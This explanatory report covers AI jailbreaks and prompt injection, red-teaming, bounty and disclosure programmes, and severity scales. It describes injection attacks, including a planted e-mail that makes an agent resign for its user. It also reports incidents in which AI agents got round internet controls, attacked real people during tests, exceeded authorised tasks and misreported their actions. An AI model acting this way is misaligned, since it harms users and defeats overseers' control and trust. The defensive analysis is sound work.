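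FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, directly estimated the cost of making four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported in July that this cost under $300 each for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attempts.

A model that held in this test could still fail elsewhere. Days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, wrote that somebody had used a universal jailbreak to get help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. (Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive, and Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.) They also mention research by one of them that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds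 of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Blocking a single jailbreak in those two models would hardly slow an attacker, because flaws were dense in the sense that Geer and Schneier discussed for software. The developer would need to block the techniques that attackers use to build jailbreaks.

AISI values strong safeguards on the best models partly because they give defenders time to prepare. The cost of building a model with a given ability has fallen quickly, so models without safeguards will probably match today's best ones before long. On this view, a safeguard that takes a determined expert seven hours to get past is still useful.

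### Why prompt injection may be permanent

Prompt injection puts the user at risk rather than the developer's rules. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that it may never go away. In a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he compares it with SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

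SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. A carelessly written website builds a command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database run it. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with empty slots, and the database treats anything put in them as data.

A language model has no such slots. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's e-mail as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. Suppose an AI assistant scores job applications for a recruiter, and a candidate hides a line in her CV telling it to approve her for interview. The developer can mark the CV as data, or train the model to prioritise instructions from other sources. David C calls this overlaying a distinction between data and instructions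 on a technology that does not have one. The training makes the model less likely to obey the CV, whereas a parameterised query makes the corresponding attack on a database impossible.

Some future model might receive instructions and data separately. That would help the recruiter, but many useful tasks require the assistant to follow instructions in what it reads. If a user asks it to do whatever her manager's latest e-mail requests, the e-mail is both data and instruction. The assistant has to judge whether the manager really sent the e-mail and whether the request is reasonable, and people make mistakes about both.

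Bullwinkel and colleagues were more hopeful. They expected prompt injections to be largely brought under control, as the buffer overflows of the early 2000s have been through layers of protection and safer design. The comparison is a little generous, because memory-safe languages enforce a rule that stops buffer overflows, and nobody has found an equivalent rule for language models. The two accounts nearly agree on what to do now. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted input may produce any output, including any private information it has seen.

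David C concludes that fixed rules outside the model should limit what it can do. He recommends a principle from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to the level of whoever supplied the content it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's e-mail could no longer access the user's files or send messages for the user, because the stranger can do neither. He distrusts filters that look for known phrases, since attackers can rephrase without limit, but thinks developers should log the model's failed actions. An attacker usually needs several attempts, and the failures may reveal the attack before it succeeds. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model.

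He worries that language models will repeat the history of SQL injection. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and safer defaults made it rare only after a decade of stolen data. Companies are now adding language models to most of their applications, often without designing for the risk.

### OpenAI's loop for its browser agent

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. Soon after its release in October 2025, users published ways to attack it. Fortune (2025) described one user who hid "copy to clipboard" actions behind buttons, so that an agent clicking a button could replace the clipboard's contents. OpenAI had included a mode in which the agent works without the user's accounts, and another that requires the user to watch the agent on sensitive sites.

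OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company searches for such attacks itself:

1. An attacking model, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding it for attacks that succeed), proposes a hidden instruction.
2. A simulator works out how the browser agent would respond, and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions.
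3. The attacker uses this record to improve the instruction, and repeats the simulation several times before choosing a final version.
4. When it discovers a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains the agent further, giving priority to the attacks on which it currently fails.
5. OpenAI sends the retrained model to all Atlas users. It also uses the records to improve its monitoring and the safeguards around the model.

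In one example, the attacker put an e-mail in a user's inbox telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the e-mail and resigned on the user's behalf. Earlier automated testing had mostly found simple failures, such as making an agent print a particular phrase, but this attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps.

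OpenAI's automated attacker can see the agent's reasoning, which outsiders cannot. Wu and colleagues had found that access to a model's reasoning makes attacks easier, so this gives the defender an advantage, much as access to source code helps in testing software. It may also lead the search towards attacks that outsiders would not find. OpenAI reported that its attacker used new strategies that had appeared neither in its human red teaming nor in outside reports. This is slight evidence that outsiders would not rediscover them, and fixing attacks that nobody else finds protects fewer users.

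The post gives no success rates, so it's impossible to tell how much the December update helped. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) quotes outside experts who called the risks "a feature not a bug". When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI described the model as "significantly more robust" to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the company's own comparison, and even a large improvement may leave users exposed. Suppose an older agent obeyed 4 per cent of hidden instructions and a newer one obeys 1 per cent. If a user's agent read one such instruction a week, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year would be 88 per cent with the older agent and 41 per cent with the newer one.

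### Bounties for jailbreaks

Developers also pay outsiders to attack their models. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters described earlier. Over about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations. Four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. That averages about $15 an hour across all participants, though the four earned nearly all of the money. AISI's experts would presumably have needed far fewer hours, since most entrants were not specialists, but Anthropic learned about several methods for less than one engineer's yearly salary.

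According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic had any definite route for reporting jailbreaks by August 2026. Both run bounties for jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted and then sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to reveal any jailbreak outside the programme without the company's consent, even after it has fixed the jailbreak. The companies use unpublished criteria to judge how serious each report is.

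Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published jailbreak would give attackers a head start until the developer blocked it, as the leaks did with PHP. But the NDAs still apply after the fix, and they may stop a researcher from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness. Software bounties traditionally asked for silence only until a fix was ready.

The secrecy also makes the bounties poor evidence about safety, because an unclaimed reward shows little if the best attackers declined to sign the NDA. Hacker News readers who discussed OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5 complained mostly about the NDA, and one wrote that the work was well within his interests but that signing was "a lot to ask".

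### Where else a researcher can report a jailbreak

The routes for reporting jailbreaks are worse outside these programmes. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) either have no disclosure programme or exclude jailbreaks from it. Google suggests using the feedback buttons in its products, because it says such flaws need long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe a method of attack and no promise of a reply. They also disputed Google's reason, since Peng and colleagues had shown that a developer can sometimes block a whole family of jailbreaks from a few examples.

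In October 2025 Barton-Cooper e-mailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that companies have a legal reason to ignore such reports, because a record that a developer knew about a danger could help a plaintiff. They offer no direct evidence that this explains any particular silence, and an overworked safety team would also leave reports unanswered. Both men report jailbreaks professionally and would benefit from better reporting channels, but other researchers have made the same complaint for some time.

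*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) called for standard reports and rules of conduct, so that developers can reproduce flaws quickly. It also called for broad disclosure programmes that protect honest researchers from legal action. Because one flaw often works on several developers' models, it proposed a shared system for passing each report to every company it affects.

By late 2026, parts of these proposals were in place. Anthropic accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 from anyone through HackerOne, without an NDA. Researchers may publish a jailbreak once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other developers about it, but they receive no money. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has passed reports of software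 flaws from finders to makers since 1988. The tool does not oblige any AI developer to respond.

Anthropic opened its channel after outside pressure. Days after Fable 5's launch, the US government shut down access to the model because of an alleged narrow jailbreak that gave help with cyberattacks. Anthropic later released the model again with a wider safety margin, so its filters also refuse many requests that are probably harmless. The filters allow Fable 5 to fix simple or known vulnerabilities, but aim to stop it from writing exploits or finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, which are the flaws defenders would most like to find first. Anthropic plans to keep blocking the riskier kinds of work until it can better check who is asking, so for now some honest researchers can't use the model for that work.

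### Recording and rating model flaws

A CVE entry works best when a flaw belongs to a particular product and its maker can issue a fix. In 2020 CERT/CC published a note warning that classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, are vulnerable to adversarial inputs. The warning was correct, but it covered almost every neural network in use, so it did not help owners decide which systems to repair first, and there was no patch to install. Spring and colleagues at CERT/CC had asked whether such weaknesses could have CVE numbers at all.

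Flaws in products that contain a model fit the CVE system better than flaws in the model itself. In June 2025 Microsoft issued a CVE number for EchoLeak, a prompt injection in its Copilot office assistant. An attacker could send an e-mail that caused Copilot to leak data from the user's files without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The entry covers this one route for stealing data, but no entry covers the model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it processes.

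Jailbreaks also need a different measure of severity. Software ratings assume that a flaw gives an attacker a specific ability, such as reading a file, but a jailbreak gives information or help that the attacker might have found elsewhere. Anthropic therefore drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks with its partners. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a similar scale later produced by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Thal (2026), in *JEF Framework Expansion*, explains a third scale, which the AI bounty programme 0DIN uses.

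| Scale | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Jailbreak Severity (Anthropic and partners, draft) | What an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works, how easily he can use it, how easily he can find it | 0 to 4 |
| Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0 (Frontier Model Forum, open for comment until 21 December 2026) | The same four things, each scored from 0 to 3 | Low to critical |
| JEF (0DIN) | How much forbidden content the model produces | 0 to 10 |

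The first two compare the jailbroken model with whatever tools attackers already have. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a common logging program that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else would have been rated severe, but one that makes a model find it today is rated zero because every scanner can detect it. The rule directs effort to jailbreaks that matter, but ratings can also fall while the safeguards stay the same. If another company releases a powerful model without safeguards, the jailbreaks of every other model are rated less severe. Ratings from different years therefore cannot show whether a developer's repairs are working.

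### Whether organisations can detect and repair flaws

In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar and colleagues interviewed model developers and security incident responders at 28 organisations. Interviewees at 25 of them lacked the right tools to secure learned models and wanted guidance. Most of the organisations had no routine for detecting or responding to attacks on their models.

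Large developers have since built such routines. Kumar is one of the Microsoft staff who wrote about the company's red team. It is much less clear how far the skills have spread to organisations that only use models. In 2025 David C still found that experienced web developers misunderstood prompt injection, often assuming that it could be fixed in the way SQL injection can. Even FAR.AI, which has contacts at most of the large developers, reports that these developers listen but dispute how serious flaws are, set their own deadlines and do not promise to act.

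An incident in 2026 gives some idea of how well specialists detect trouble. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got round the controls meant to keep it off the internet and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company stopped the training run only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The agent was running on OpenAI's own systems, where the company could watch everything it did. A company that buys access to a model has fewer records and may not have anyone assigned to read them.

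AISI had a worse experience when some of its agents, during a test of hacking skills, used their internet access to act against real people who had no part in the exercise. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume, after the institute had tightened internet access, begun to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. A tester whose tool chooses its own targets needs stronger barriers than the spare machine Karger and Schell practised on.

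### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

Testers who find a flaw before release can recommend that the developer not release the model. OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but on 28 September it announced that it had shelved the release because of internal test results.

The tests found that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes went beyond the task a user had authorised without asking permission. It also used outside tools when this was unsafe, and did not always report its actions accurately. OpenAI described it as more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

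These failures are difficult to patch because they are closely related to behaviour the developer wanted. Jain said that the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became hard. An agent that persists may keep going past the point where it should have asked. Further training to make it stop and ask could bring back the laziness, so OpenAI would have to balance persistence against asking.

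A software maker that finds a serious flaw after release has to get every machine patched before attackers reach it, as PHP's developers did. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra before its users had it, which protected all of them without requiring them to do anything. The company gave up a product launch shortly before its developer conference, which makes the decision more credible than a statement of principle. However, it didn't publish the test results or the standard that the model failed to meet, and it was under scrutiny at the time for the behaviour of its agents. Outsiders cannot tell whether another company, or OpenAI under less scrutiny, would have released the model.

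GPT-6 Astra remained on the market after AISI found it more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. The decision shows that OpenAI would not accept a model that did worse than the last one on these tests, which is a weaker standard than a fixed limit.

By 1 December AISI had tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on "Zero Energy", a simulated company network that had taken five months to build. The model broke through in just over five hours without human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had switched off the usual safeguards and assigned nobody to defend the network, so the result measures skill at attacking. It does not show whether the model stays within its instructions or reports honestly on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 over faults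 in both areas.
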